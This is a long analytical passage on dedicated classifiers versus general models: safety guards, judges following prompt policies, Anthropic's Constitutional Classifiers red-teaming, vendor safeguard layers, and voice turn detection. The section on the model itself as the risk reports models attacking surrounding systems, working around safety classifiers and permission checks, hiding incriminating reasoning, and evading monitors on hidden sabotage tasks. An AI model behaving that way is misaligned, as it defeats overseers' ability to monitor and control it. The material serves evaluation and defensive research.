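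GPT-5.4, working from instructions alone, rejected 77.8% of malicious actions and 80.4% of harmless ones when it saw the full record. When it saw a summary, it rejected 74.8% and 80.9%. It was slightly more likely to reject a harmless action than a malicious one, which is worse than random guessing. A fine-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters rejected 95.8% of malicious actions and 5.0% of harmless ones. Even a simple statistical classifier that counts words, given the same structured record as Mistral, rejected 90.9% of malicious actions and 17.7% of harmless ones.

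The word counter could outperform GPT-5.4 without understanding agents better. Yan's team generated the harmful combinations by a common procedure, so a classifier could learn the regularities from labelled episodes. GPT-5.4 had no such episodes, and general knowledge doesn't reveal which settings a benchmark's designers have made dangerous. The trained classifiers also had thresholds chosen on the training data. A different threshold might have helped GPT-5.4, but at the one it used, its verdicts contained almost no information about which actions were malicious.

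But the same thing happens in real organisations. The hospital's rules about who may see which record are as arbitrary to the model as this benchmark's settings. JPMorgan's small guardrails, which beat GPT-5.2 on two of the bank's own rules, also had the advantage of training on examples of those rules.

This advantage shrinks as the material becomes less like the examples. On tools from two other benchmarks, the guard from Yan's team still missed only 2.4% of malicious actions, but it rejected 25.5% of harmless ones. When Liao and colleagues tried CompanionGuard on conversations from a real companion app, its score for naming the harm was 41.5%, down from 68.3% on their own test but still well above Llama Guard 3's 23.3%. Neither team reports how the general models did on this new material, where they would have had the best chance of outperforming the guards.

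Both experiments also tested the general models without the labelled examples, but the hospital could put a few dozen labelled requests in the large model's prompt, or fine-tune a large model if the vendor allows it. The experiments show that labelled examples help a great deal, and that a small model with them can beat a large one without them. They did not test whether the small model would still win if both had them.

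### Policies in the prompt

Labelled examples go out of date when the policy changes. A developer with a fixed policy can train a classifier for it, as Anthropic does with the written list behind its Constitutional Classifiers. But a hospital that revises its rules every month would rather edit a prompt than retrain a classifier, and general models look like the obvious choice for that.

Models used as safety judges follow edits to the policy in their prompt less faithfully than users probably assume. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, three built for safety and ten general models. The judges were about equally accurate with the standard safety policy in the prompt and with no policy at all. An ordinary test therefore can't show whether a judge is applying the policy it was given or the one it learned in training.

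To separate the two, Alloula's team changed the policy. One version allowed any mention of self-harm and forbade any sexual content. A stricter version forbade even neutral information about a sensitive subject. On 779 items in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new policies. They changed about 5%, and their accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points.

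The judges could generally follow a written policy, but some had difficulty when it contradicted what they had learned to treat as dangerous. Under an absurd policy that forbade only ball sports, most of them sorted sports prompts perfectly. Some failed when they had to allow a prompt that was harmful in the ordinary sense but unrelated to sport. The Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya got 15–45% of these wrong, and two safety-specific judges, Llama Guard and Nemotron, also did poorly.

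Most of the hospital's rules don't conflict with a general model's training. The model will probably apply a rule that callers may not learn which ward a patient is on. A rule that pharmacists may ask about lethal doses may conflict with that training, so the hospital should test it on labelled requests before relying on the model. An easy remedy is to leave safety out of the instructions. When Alloula's team asked the judges to sort prompts into "1" and "2" under the same definitions, without mentioning safety, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often in response to the new policies.

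Existing guards are no better at this, and some are worse. In the CompanionSafe experiment, giving the guards the new list of harms lowered Llama Guard 3's F1 on harmful replies from 35.4% to 26.4% and Qwen3Guard's from 56.1% to 43.7%. Only gpt-oss-safeguard improved, from 48.2% to 58.5%. A frequently changing policy is therefore a reason to prefer a general model to an off-the-shelf guard, but the tests are still necessary.

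Giving a judge model new facts is easier than giving it new rules. Alloula's team wrote 194 English prompts around slang and events from after July 2024. Explaining the unfamiliar term in the prompt raised the judges' F1 by 0.06 on average, and unrelated explanations did no noticeable harm. With the relevant explanations, some weaker models caught up with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If callers start using a new street name for a drug, the hospital can add a line to the checker's prompt instead of retraining a model.

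### Waiting for a verdict

A guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a label is much slower than one that gives only the label, because it generates the text one token at a time. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) timed both kinds and trained a third that reasons without writing. They started from a guard that writes out its reasoning on three questions: whether the request is harmful, whether the answer refuses it, and whether the answer is harmful. In three stages of training, they replaced the text for each question with a single hidden state, a list of numbers that the model feeds back to itself. The finished guard stops reasoning once it is likely enough that its reasoning is complete, on average after fewer than two hidden states.

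| Guard, 8 billion weights unless noted | How it reaches a verdict | Time per input | Average F1 on the three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Label only | 64 ms | 84.5% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | Label only | 74 ms | 81.7% |
| GuardReasoner | Written reasoning, then label | 792 ms | 84.0% |
| REALGUARD | Hidden reasoning, then label | 57 ms | 84.9% |

Llama Guard 3, which answers only two of the three questions, took 29 milliseconds. The written reasoning doesn't seem worth the extra time here, since Qwen3Guard did slightly better in a twelfth of the time. Hidden reasoning helped more. When Liu's team trained the same starting model on labels alone, it scored 2 points lower than REALGUARD. If someone at the hospital wants to know why the guard blocked a caller, a separate small model can write an explanation afterwards in about 245 milliseconds.

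Liu's team didn't time any large general model. The receptionist's language model takes about 300 milliseconds to produce its first word, so a one-word verdict would take at least that long, and a verdict after written reasoning could take seconds. The guards' times come from batches of eight inputs, so a single request on the hospital's own server might be faster or slower.

These delays matter most when someone is waiting in silence. The hospital can send the caller's words to the checker and the receptionist's language model at the same time. A 57-millisecond check then finishes well before the reply begins, so the caller notices no delay. A 792-millisecond check could add up to half a second to the three quarters of a second that the caller already waits. In a typed conversation, an extra half second is tolerable. An agent that makes 200 tool calls, with a check before each, would wait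 about 11 seconds in total for the fast guard and more than two and a half minutes for the slow one, but even the longer wait hardly matters if the job takes an afternoon. Anthropic evidently accepts a similar delay for the Sonnet-based classifier in auto mode.

A system can also reserve the slow check for cases that need it. In *AgentTrust*, Yang applies rules first, sends the actions they can't settle to a general judge, and derives new rules from the judge's verdicts. Over a simulated stream of actions, the share sent to the judge fell from 50% to 44%. The judge also received similar past cases, and its accuracy on the actions that no rule could settle rose from 71% to 80%. Yang stored a past case only when two judges had agreed on it, because storing every verdict of a single judge had brought almost no improvement.

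## Does a classifier add protection to a model that already refuses?

To measure how much protection a safety classifier adds, testers have to run the same attacks on the model with and without the classifier. Anthropic has published unusually detailed results of this kind for the classifiers that guard Claude against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attacks are jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training.

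### Classifiers trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which Anthropic published in January 2025. It is based on a written list of allowed and forbidden content, called a constitution. For example, the list allows explanations of household chemicals but forbids help with purifying restricted ones. A version of Claude without safety training wrote requests and answers to match the categories on the list. Sharma's team then had models translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples, and generate new attacks from descriptions of known ones. The team also added harmless conversations to reduce false alarms.

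One fine-tuned Claude model checked the user's request. Another read Claude's reply as it was generated and estimated, after every token, whether the whole reply would be harmful, so the system could stop it partway through.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for everyday use. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports obtained answers to all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One report seemed to, but only because a bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply, which shows that a separate component can fail because of how engineers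 connect it, even when it classifies correctly.

The team trained new classifiers for practical use from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a longer list of permitted subjects. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry, so it most affected people with honest reasons to ask about chemicals.

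### The same attacks with and without the classifiers

Sharma's team made two comparisons, one with the prototype and one with the practical version. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Attacks | Claude without safety training | Claude with safety training | Classifiers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of attempts on the prototype | 16% | 14% | 0.5% |
| Chemical-weapons jailbreaks of kinds not used in training | All, by selection | 86% | 4.4% |

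The 14% and the 86% are consistent because they come from different sets of attacks. Most of the attempts in the first row failed even against a model with no safety training, probably because the attackers had reworded the questions so heavily that the answers were no longer much use. The second row contains only jailbreaks that had worked on such a model. Among attacks that worked without safety training, adding it stopped about one in eight in the first row and one in seven in the second. In both rows, the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that safety training did not.

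The net-value formula uses this number, the share of the model's failures that the classifier also misses. The hospital example used an assumed value of 40%, and Anthropic measured about 5%. The second row is the better evidence, because the classifiers in the first row refused 44% of ordinary traffic. But the attackers in the second row's test couldn't adapt to the classifiers, because Sharma's team had fixed the set of jailbreaks in advance. The 86% applies to prompts that people had designed to defeat refusals, not to ordinary harmful requests.

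The same experiment also compared the trained classifiers with a general model given labelled examples, which the tests of CompanionGuard and of unfamiliar tools didn't do. Sharma's team prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model than Haiku, to act as the classifier, once with plain instructions, once with written reasoning and once with 32 examples from the training set. The fine-tuned Haiku classifiers let through fewer jailbreaks than any of these, caused fewer extra refusals and needed less computing. The result applies to models of early 2025, and Haiku was trained on far more than 32 examples, but it suggests that a few dozen examples in a prompt don't fully replace training.

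### One reader for the request and the reply

Anthropic's testers later found two kinds of attack that got past the separate classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, built in three steps.

They began by replacing the two classifiers with a single one that processes the request and reply together. It first assesses the request alone, then reassesses the whole exchange every few tokens as Claude writes. The old request classifier did this well without special training. The new setup used more compute because a larger model had to process every reply.

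The next step was a cascade, with a cheap classifier in front that escalates only suspicious exchanges. The cost per exchange is:

cost = cost of first stage + share escalated × cost of second stage

The first-stage model cost about a third as much as the second-stage model and sent about 10% of traffic to it. If running the second stage on all traffic costs 1 unit, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 0.33 ÷ 0.43, or 77%, of that. Making the first stage cheaper would therefore save much more than making the second stage cheaper by the same proportion.

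The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single classifier. A newer second-stage model and better software accounted for a threefold reduction, and using two stages accounted for the remaining factor of 1.8. That factor is a little less than the 2.3 that the rounded figures above imply.

### A probe as the first stage

The last step replaced the small first-stage model with a linear probe on Claude's own activations. For each token, the probe multiplies the activations from every layer by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. Cunningham's team use Google's open model Gemma 3 to show how much less computation a probe needs. A probe on the version with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

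Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole conversation. Suppose a caller spends three minutes arranging an appointment and then asks for a neighbour's test results. The conversation counts as harmful, but its first three minutes are innocent, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring them as innocent. Cunningham's team solved this in two ways. They averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word couldn't condemn a conversation, and they gave each position in the conversation a weight in training:

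weight of position t = exp(score at t ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(score ÷ τ) over all positions

The constant τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. In a harmful conversation, the probe learns mostly from the passages it already scores highly, and the small talk has little effect. In a harmless conversation, a high-scoring false alarm gets a large weight, so training corrects it strongly.

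On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe did better than the small first-stage model and almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Attacks succeeded against it about 1.4% of the time. The probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests, which is acceptable in a first stage.

In the finished system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. Because the probe itself uses almost no compute, the formula gives 0.055 units, about an eighth of the cascade's 0.43. Cunningham's team report the same eightfold reduction, and they put the total at 3.5% of the compute the old system used. The old system added 23.7% to Claude's compute, so the new one adds about 0.8%, close to Anthropic's published estimate of about 1%.

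### Do the probe and the classifier make different mistakes?

After the probe escalates an exchange, the system decides whether to block it using a weighted average of the probe's score (0.55) and the classifier's score (0.45). This works better than either part alone. It also works better than averaging two external classifiers, even though the second classifier takes far more compute to run than the probe.

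The likely reason is that the probe and an external classifier err more independently than two external classifiers do. Cunningham's team used the probe and each classifier to rank the red-team exchanges by harmfulness, then compared the rankings. The rankings from the probe and the external classifier agreed less than those from the two external classifiers, even though all of them were trained on the same kind of data. This fits Yang's finding that a list of text patterns complemented a language model better than a second language model did.

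This is good evidence for combining a probe with a classifier, but it doesn't justify multiplying their miss rates. The correlation between rankings covers every exchange, including those that both checkers judged correctly, whereas the risk depends on how often both fail on the same exchange. The result also doesn't show how independent the probe is of Claude's own refusals, because it compares only the two checkers.

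### How much safer is the successor?

Anthropic paid people to attack each version with eight forbidden questions. Cunningham's team count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them in at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives:

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Computing, old system = 100 | Production traffic refused |
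|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent over 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness in 198,000 queries, compared with one per 53,000 in the old system. None of them found a universal jailbreak for the final system.

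The counts are too small to rank the newer systems. If the old system and the single classifier were equally robust, a gap at least as large as 13 against 2 would appear about 25% of the time. For the final system, the chance is about 15%. The three successors together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a difference that large from the old system would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. So the new approach is probably more robust, but the evidence doesn't show that each step improved on the last. Anthropic also changed half of the questions and the rewards along the way, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

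The saving in computing is much more certain than the gain in robustness. The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's comparison suggests. Anthropic compares the final 0.05% with the 2025 paper's 0.38%, but its own later version of the old design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Anthropic measured the 0.05% by having the system score real traffic without blocking any of it. The hospital shouldn't expect a rate that low, which would mean turning away five callers a month instead of 196, because nearly all of its callers ask about medical matters, while hardly any of Claude's users ask about anything close to weapons.

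The attackers weren't the strongest available either. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools. All the figures above come from Anthropic's tests of its own product, although Cunningham and colleagues published their work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and thank British and American government institutes for attacking versions of the system. The tests also cover one narrow subject, on which experts can write a fairly clear list of what to forbid.

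More importantly, these tests don't show whether classifiers remain useful, because they compare one set of classifiers with another and never with Claude alone. The measurements with and without classifiers date from 2025, and the models have become much better at refusing since then.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both surrounding their strongest models with classifiers. Their documents describe these layers:

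| Safeguard | Used with | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | Trained into the main model |
| Probe or activation classifier | Fable 5.1, Astra | Small classifier that reads the main model's activations |
| Cyber classifier for escalated traffic | Fable 5.1 | Separate language model |
| System-level safety classifiers | Astra | Separate from the main model |
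| Misalignment monitor | Astra | Classifiers that read the model's reasoning and actions |

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, while Anthropic offers Mythos, which has looser safeguards, only to vetted people and organisations. Fable's protection against cyberattacks follows the two-stage design of the newer Constitutional Classifiers. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!*, the classifiers on its predecessor, Fable 5, also covered biology, chemistry and some other subjects. Anthropic kept the biological safeguards for Fable 5.1.

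On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused. The classifiers flagged Anthropic's cyber tests so consistently that Fable performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them. With its safeguards off, Fable turned known browser bugs into working exploits in 245 of 250 trials. For these tasks, the classifiers account for nearly all of the difference between what the public gets and what the model can do. They also let Anthropic sell the model's other abilities to everyone.

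Classifiers also block some legitimate requests. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 blocks less defensive security work than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. It says it gave Fable's classifier a wider safety margin because Fable has greater cyber ability.

The newer model, Fable 5.1, also did not refuse more reliably by itself. Anthropic tested it on plainly harmful requests in seven languages, with no system prompt and no classifiers. It failed to respond safely to 5.33% of them, nearly double the 2.91% for the older Mythos 5. Anthropic grades these answers strictly. When it compared Fable 5.1 with Opus 5, it attributed most of the shortfall to questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 often discouraged use but still gave too much detail.

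Most of those failures disappeared without a classifier. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer app, Fable 5.1 responded safely to 99.53% of harmful requests, so about a page of instructions removed 91% of the failures. Refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 0.34%. Writing its policy into the prompt might therefore give the hospital much of the protection it wants against people who openly ask for something harmful. However, the test used single requests, not the determined attacks that are the main reason for having the classifiers.

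Outside testers attacked Fable with its classifiers on. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests on it and got no working exploit from Fable alone. Another, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker that obtained useful information on two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. But Anthropic doesn't report results for the same attacks with the classifiers off, so nobody can calculate from these results how much protection the classifiers added.

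### Better refusals in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's figures are the best recent support for the view that models are taking over the work of classifiers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, and its successor, Astra, refused 91.5%. Classifiers could therefore have added up to 41 percentage points of protection to Sol but can add at most 8.5 to Astra. Resistance to prompt injection improved even more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the rate of successful defence against instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut failures by 94%. Both results describe the model without its production classifiers.

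Judging by the jailbreak test, equally good classifiers would be worth about a fifth as much with Astra as with Sol if attackers and the harm they can do had stayed the same. But Astra is the first model that OpenAI places at its Critical level of cyber capability, which means that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. If a failure now does five times as much damage, the classifiers are worth about as much as before.

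OpenAI kept the classifiers and added to them. It now runs a misalignment monitor whenever a customer's copy of Astra uses tools, which it says uses significant compute. The monitor looks for unauthorised actions by the model itself, with or without a malicious user, and can stop them. The decision to add it doesn't show how much the monitor helps, because OpenAI's own safety framework requires safeguards at this level and a company has reputational reasons to have them. But OpenAI pays for the computing and admits that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, so it presumably expects a real benefit.

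In the long run, OpenAI wants models so well aligned "that these safeguards are never triggered". Even then, a monitor can still be worth running if nobody has a better way to confirm that the model is behaving as intended.

### When the model itself is the risk

OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a very hard assigned task. Without production safeguards, Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests that simulated a benchmark, and Astra never did. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 28 September 2026 that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to The Next Web, the testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers.

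AISI's result is evidence against assuming that a more capable model needs fewer outside checks. It doesn't show that the classifiers would have stopped the attacks, because they weren't running. It is also weak evidence of how often the public version of Astra behaves this way. AISI wrote of an earlier test that it turns these filters off to see what a model can do, and that the public doesn't get the models in that form. The increase may partly reflect skill, since a weaker model might attempt the same attack and fail. OpenAI's revised system card says that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

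Outside checks may also find it harder to catch misbehavior by a more capable model. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that, in fewer than 0.01% of responses, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task.

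Anthropic tests its monitors by asking a model to complete a hidden task without being detected. An older model, Mythos Preview, succeeded in 15% of attempts against a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since rebuilt the monitor on the newer Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 succeeded against the new monitor in 13.9% of attempts when it could reason first, close to the older model's rate, but in 22% when it couldn't.

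## Speech: are separate voice-activity and turn detectors still needed?

Callers rarely try to trick a turn detector, so general-purpose models should be able to take over its job sooner than a safety classifier's. Speech recognition was also one of Sutton's examples, and OpenAI has already dropped the turn detector from GPT-Live's live audio path. But a voice assistant has three jobs: noticing when someone is speaking, judging when a caller has finished a turn, and, while it is talking, telling an interruption from a short acknowledgement such as "mm-hm" (a backchannel). General models are taking over the judgements about turns much faster than speech detection.

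### How the detectors work

The simplest VAD measures loudness. For each short frame of audio it calculates

energy = √(average of the squared sample values in the frame)

and reports speech whenever the energy is above a fixed threshold. A slammed door therefore counts as speech, and a patient who whispers may not. A learned VAD such as Silero gets its speech probabilities from a small neural network that its developers train on speech and other sounds. It can ignore the door, but it can't tell a pause for thought from the end of a turn.

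The hospital receptionist uses a silence timer to decide when to reply, but human timing makes the timer hard to set. *TURNBENCH* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) measured the silences in recorded conversations. The median pause within a turn was 0.51 seconds, but the median gap before a reply was only 0.38 seconds when the other person waited for silence. A timer long enough to outlast an ordinary pause therefore replies later than a person typically would.

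Tsoi, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Turn*, show what this costs. They ran Silero with three timer settings on 1,185 Chinese utterances, 78% of which contained at least one pause:

| Silence required | Speaker interrupted | End signalled within 320 ms | End signalled within 640 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 ms | 60.0% | 33.9% | 39.7% |
| 480 ms | 45.7% | 10.4% | 52.5% |
| 640 ms | 27.0% | 5.0% | 61.6% |

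No setting works well, and the hospital receptionist's 700 milliseconds is close to the last row.

A semantic end-of-turn detector also uses the caller's words and intonation. *Easy Turn* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) connects the audio-processing part of Whisper, OpenAI's general speech recogniser, to a language model with half a billion weights. The detector first transcribes what the caller said, then labels it as complete, incomplete, a backchannel or a request to stop. It chose the right label 95.75% of the time on average. Versions with only the text or only the sound were right about 86% of the time, and a version with both but no transcription step was right 88% of the time. The text alone shows that "I'd like to see Dr Lopez on" is unfinished, but when a caller says "Tuesday" and stops, the detector may need the intonation to tell whether they have finished.

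Tsoi's team also started from Whisper. They trained its audio encoder to judge whether the speaker has finished and to predict how long the silence will last. The silences don't need manual labels because the recording shows when the person spoke again. This detector interrupted 5.0% of the speakers and signalled the end of the turn within 320 milliseconds for 86.7%. The comparison with Silero somewhat favours this detector because it was trained on data from the same collection of recordings as the test.

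An even smaller addition can be enough. In *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders*, Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke (2026) trained only a linear probe on the output of Whisper's unchanged encoder. They trained the probe on one of five languages and tested how well it separated turn ends from ongoing speech in the other four. It scored only 0.017 lower than a probe trained on the language being tested, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whisper, a general speech recogniser, evidently already extracts most of the information a turn detector needs.

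Voice activity projection (VAP) continuously predicts when each of two speakers will talk in the near future, rather than classifying the present moment. Its training labels come from recorded conversations, where the next stretch of audio shows who spoke. VAP signals the end of a turn when the predicted chance that the current speaker will continue drops, and an interruption when the predicted chance that the other person will speak rises. In principle, it can act before any silence begins.

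A full-duplex model makes no separate prediction of this kind. Moshi, an early open model, takes in the caller's audio while producing its own. At each step it outputs either speech or silence, so it takes the turn by starting to speak. Engineers therefore don't have a score to read or a threshold to adjust.

### TurnBench

TurnBench, published in August 2026, is the broadest comparison of these approaches. It contains 30 hours of English conversation in 154 dialogues, recorded by 53 pairs of voice actors. There are six types of dialogue, including casual chat, argument and instruction, and three people labelled every segment. Jiang's team tested 14 systems on 116 of the dialogues. In the table, a signal counts towards recall if it comes between a quarter of a second before the end of a turn and three seconds after it. The false-positive rate is the share of mid-turn pauses that the system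 mistook for the end of a turn.

| System | How it decides | Recall | False-positive rate | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy VAD | Loudness | 71.8% | 63.2% | −117 ms |
| OpenAI Server VAD | Length of silence | 95.5% | 52.5% | 282 ms |
| OpenAI Semantic VAD | Silence and meaning | 30.3% | 1.8% | 793 ms |
| VAP | Forecast of both speakers | 84.5% | 5.5% | 368 ms |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | Full-duplex model | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1,234 ms |
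| Moshi | Full-duplex model | 23.3% | 4.4% | 702 ms |

The energy VAD has a negative delay because it fires at nearly every dip in the sound, including some just before the speaker finishes, not because it predicts when the speaker will finish.

The dialogues contain about 52 mid-turn pauses for every 100 turn ends. At those rates, an automated hospital receptionist using Server VAD would detect 96 of the 100 ends but talk over the caller in 27 of the 52 pauses. With Semantic VAD, it would talk over the caller in only one pause, but after 70 of the ends it would take more than three seconds to answer or not answer. With VAP, it would detect 84 or 85 ends and talk over the caller in three pauses. Server VAD and Semantic VAD are two modes of the same OpenAI product, and Jiang's team tested commercial tools as supplied, so better settings might bring both modes closer to VAP.

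VAP, a dedicated component, beats the full-duplex models Gemini and Moshi on recall and delay, but much of the gap may come from tuning that those two models didn't receive. Jiang's team fine-tuned every predictor whose training pipeline they could get, probably including VAP, on 104 hours of similar conversation that they had labelled by the same rules. They also chose VAP's threshold on a separate part of the benchmark.

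The two delays are also measured to different points. VAP's 368 milliseconds run until it signals that the turn is over, while Gemini's 1,234 milliseconds run until it starts to talk, so they include the time to compose an answer and send it over the network. If the hospital's language model needs 300 milliseconds to produce its first word, a receptionist with VAP will have taken 668 milliseconds before the synthesiser makes a sound.

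VAP may also have had a clue that no live assistant gets, which is the sound of the other person starting to reply. In its original form it receives audio from both speakers, and *A Hierarchical End-of-Turn Model with Primary Speaker Segmentation for Real-Time Conversational AI* (Helwani, Do and colleagues, 2026) warns that such a model can learn to detect the end of one person's turn from the start of the other's. This clue is often available in TurnBench's recordings. Excluding interruptions, the typical reply begins 151 milliseconds before the turn ends, so the other person has typically been talking for about half a second by the time VAP signals. The hospital's receptionist can't use this clue because it has to give the reply itself.

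The full-duplex models had the opposite problem. Jiang's team played the model one speaker's side of a recorded conversation, and the model took the other speaker's part. The recorded speaker couldn't react to anything the model said, so the conversation soon stopped making sense. Moshi gradually fell silent in the longer sessions, which lowers its recall score regardless of what it had detected.

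A fairer comparison is between Gemini and two dedicated detectors that Jiang's team used as published. Kyutai's detector, which works alongside a speech recogniser, had a recall of 77.3%, and Smart Turn v3 had 75.2%. Both were about 10 points above Gemini, but each raised more than twice as many false alarms and took about a second before any answer could begin. Gemini would already be talking by the time the hospital's language model produced its first word. On this evidence, dedicated detectors still catch more turn ends, but a good full-duplex model interrupts less and may well answer sooner. GPT-Live wasn't among the 14 systems, so the results don't show how the newest full-duplex products would do.

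People who train and test voice assistants still need a voice-activity detector (VAD), even though the assistants may no longer need one when they run. Full-duplex models don't output their end-of-turn decisions, so Jiang's team ran a VAD on the models' speech to find where it began. They also used a VAD to cut the original recordings into segments for labelling. Sharon's team used Silero, another VAD, to place turn boundaries accurately.

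### Interruptions and "mm-hm"

While the receptionist is reading out appointment times, the caller may say "mm-hm" or "no, wait". Both begin as a sudden voice on the line, and for the first fraction of a second no detector can tell them apart. TurnBench therefore shows a direct trade between speed and accuracy:

| System | Interruptions detected | Backchannels and noises taken for interruptions | Median delay |
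|---|---|---|---|
| Energy VAD | 99.6% | 44.5% | 123 ms |
| OpenAI Server VAD | 99.0% | 45.8% | 184 ms |
| OpenAI Semantic VAD | 48.4% | 27.1% | 196 ms |
| Kyutai | 89.8% | 8.1% | 559 ms |
| VAP | 94.5% | 10.7% | 994 ms |

False alarms matter a lot here because the recordings contain about 15 backchannels and stray noises for every real interruption. At that ratio, an assistant with Server VAD would stop talking needlessly seven times for each interruption it caught, and one with VAP about 1.7 times. Callers probably say "mm-hm" to a machine less often than to a friend, so the hospital's ratio should be lower. All the systems raised more false alarms in casual chat than in arguments, where people acknowledge each other less.

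In the recordings, speakers who lost the floor to an interruption kept talking for a median of 1.48 seconds first, so a one-second delay isn't slow by human standards. That leaves time for a detector to process what the caller is saying, which favours models that understand speech over those that only detect it. Jiang's team couldn't measure how well full-duplex models do this, because they had no way to guarantee that the model would be talking when the recorded person interrupted.

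### Moving the decision into the language model

The case for absorption is stronger in systems whose developers trained a language model specifically to manage turns. *DuplexCascade* (Yang, Fujita and Sudo, 2026) keeps the usual chain of recogniser, language model and synthesiser but removes the VAD. Every 0.6 seconds, the language model receives any new text from the recogniser, or a silence marker if there is none. It then outputs a marker of its own, which can indicate that the caller is still speaking, has finished or is thinking, or can signal an interruption or a backchannel. If the caller has finished, the model's reply follows the marker.

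Training the model to do this took five hours on eight graphics processors and used no audio. Yang's team cut 50,000 written dialogues into short pieces and inserted artificial pauses, interruptions and acknowledgements. The model lost a little general ability, scoring 65.4 on a set of spoken tasks compared with 69.7 for the same language model in an ordinary chain. Since a model can learn to detect turns with so little training and loss of ability, the case for keeping the turn detector as a separate product is weak.

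Li and colleagues went further with UAF and put speech detection, recognition of the caller's voice, transcription, turn-taking and the answer itself into one model. They fine-tuned it from Qwen3-Omni, a general audio model with 30 billion weights. They then compared its turn-taking with the original model's and with that of *Easy Turn*, which is about 35 times smaller:

| What the caller does | Qwen3-Omni, correct | UAF, correct | Easy Turn, correct |
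|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes a turn | 91.3% | 96.5% | 96.3% |
| Pauses in mid-turn | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.7% |
| Says "mm-hm" | 28.0% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| Asks the assistant to stop | 18.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% |

The general model could judge the end of a turn fairly well without special training, but it failed at backchannels and requests to stop until Li's team trained it on them. After training, UAF did best in every row, though its lead over the small detector is slight. The last two rows are based on 100 examples each.

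Increasing UAF's size helped much more when other people were talking. Unlike an ordinary VAD, UAF first receives a few seconds of the caller's voice and then ignores other speakers. In heavy noise, the 3-billion-parameter version got 38% of the caller's words wrong, the 7-billion version 15%, and the full model 5%. In quiet conditions, the 7-billion version did as well as the full model. This is a reason to expect better general models to do this job better for callers in noisy places, such as busy hospital wards.

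Speech detection itself hardly improved. UAF scored 97.57% on F1 and Silero scored 97.48%, although UAF has some 60,000 times as many weights. F1 also hides a difference between them. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply these error rates:

| Detector | Speech missed | Other sound taken for speech |
|---|---|---|
| Silero | 3.4% | 13% |
| UAF | 2.0% | 23% |

About 89% of the test audio was speech, so false alarms on the rest barely affect F1. Silero might well be the better detector on a line with long silences.

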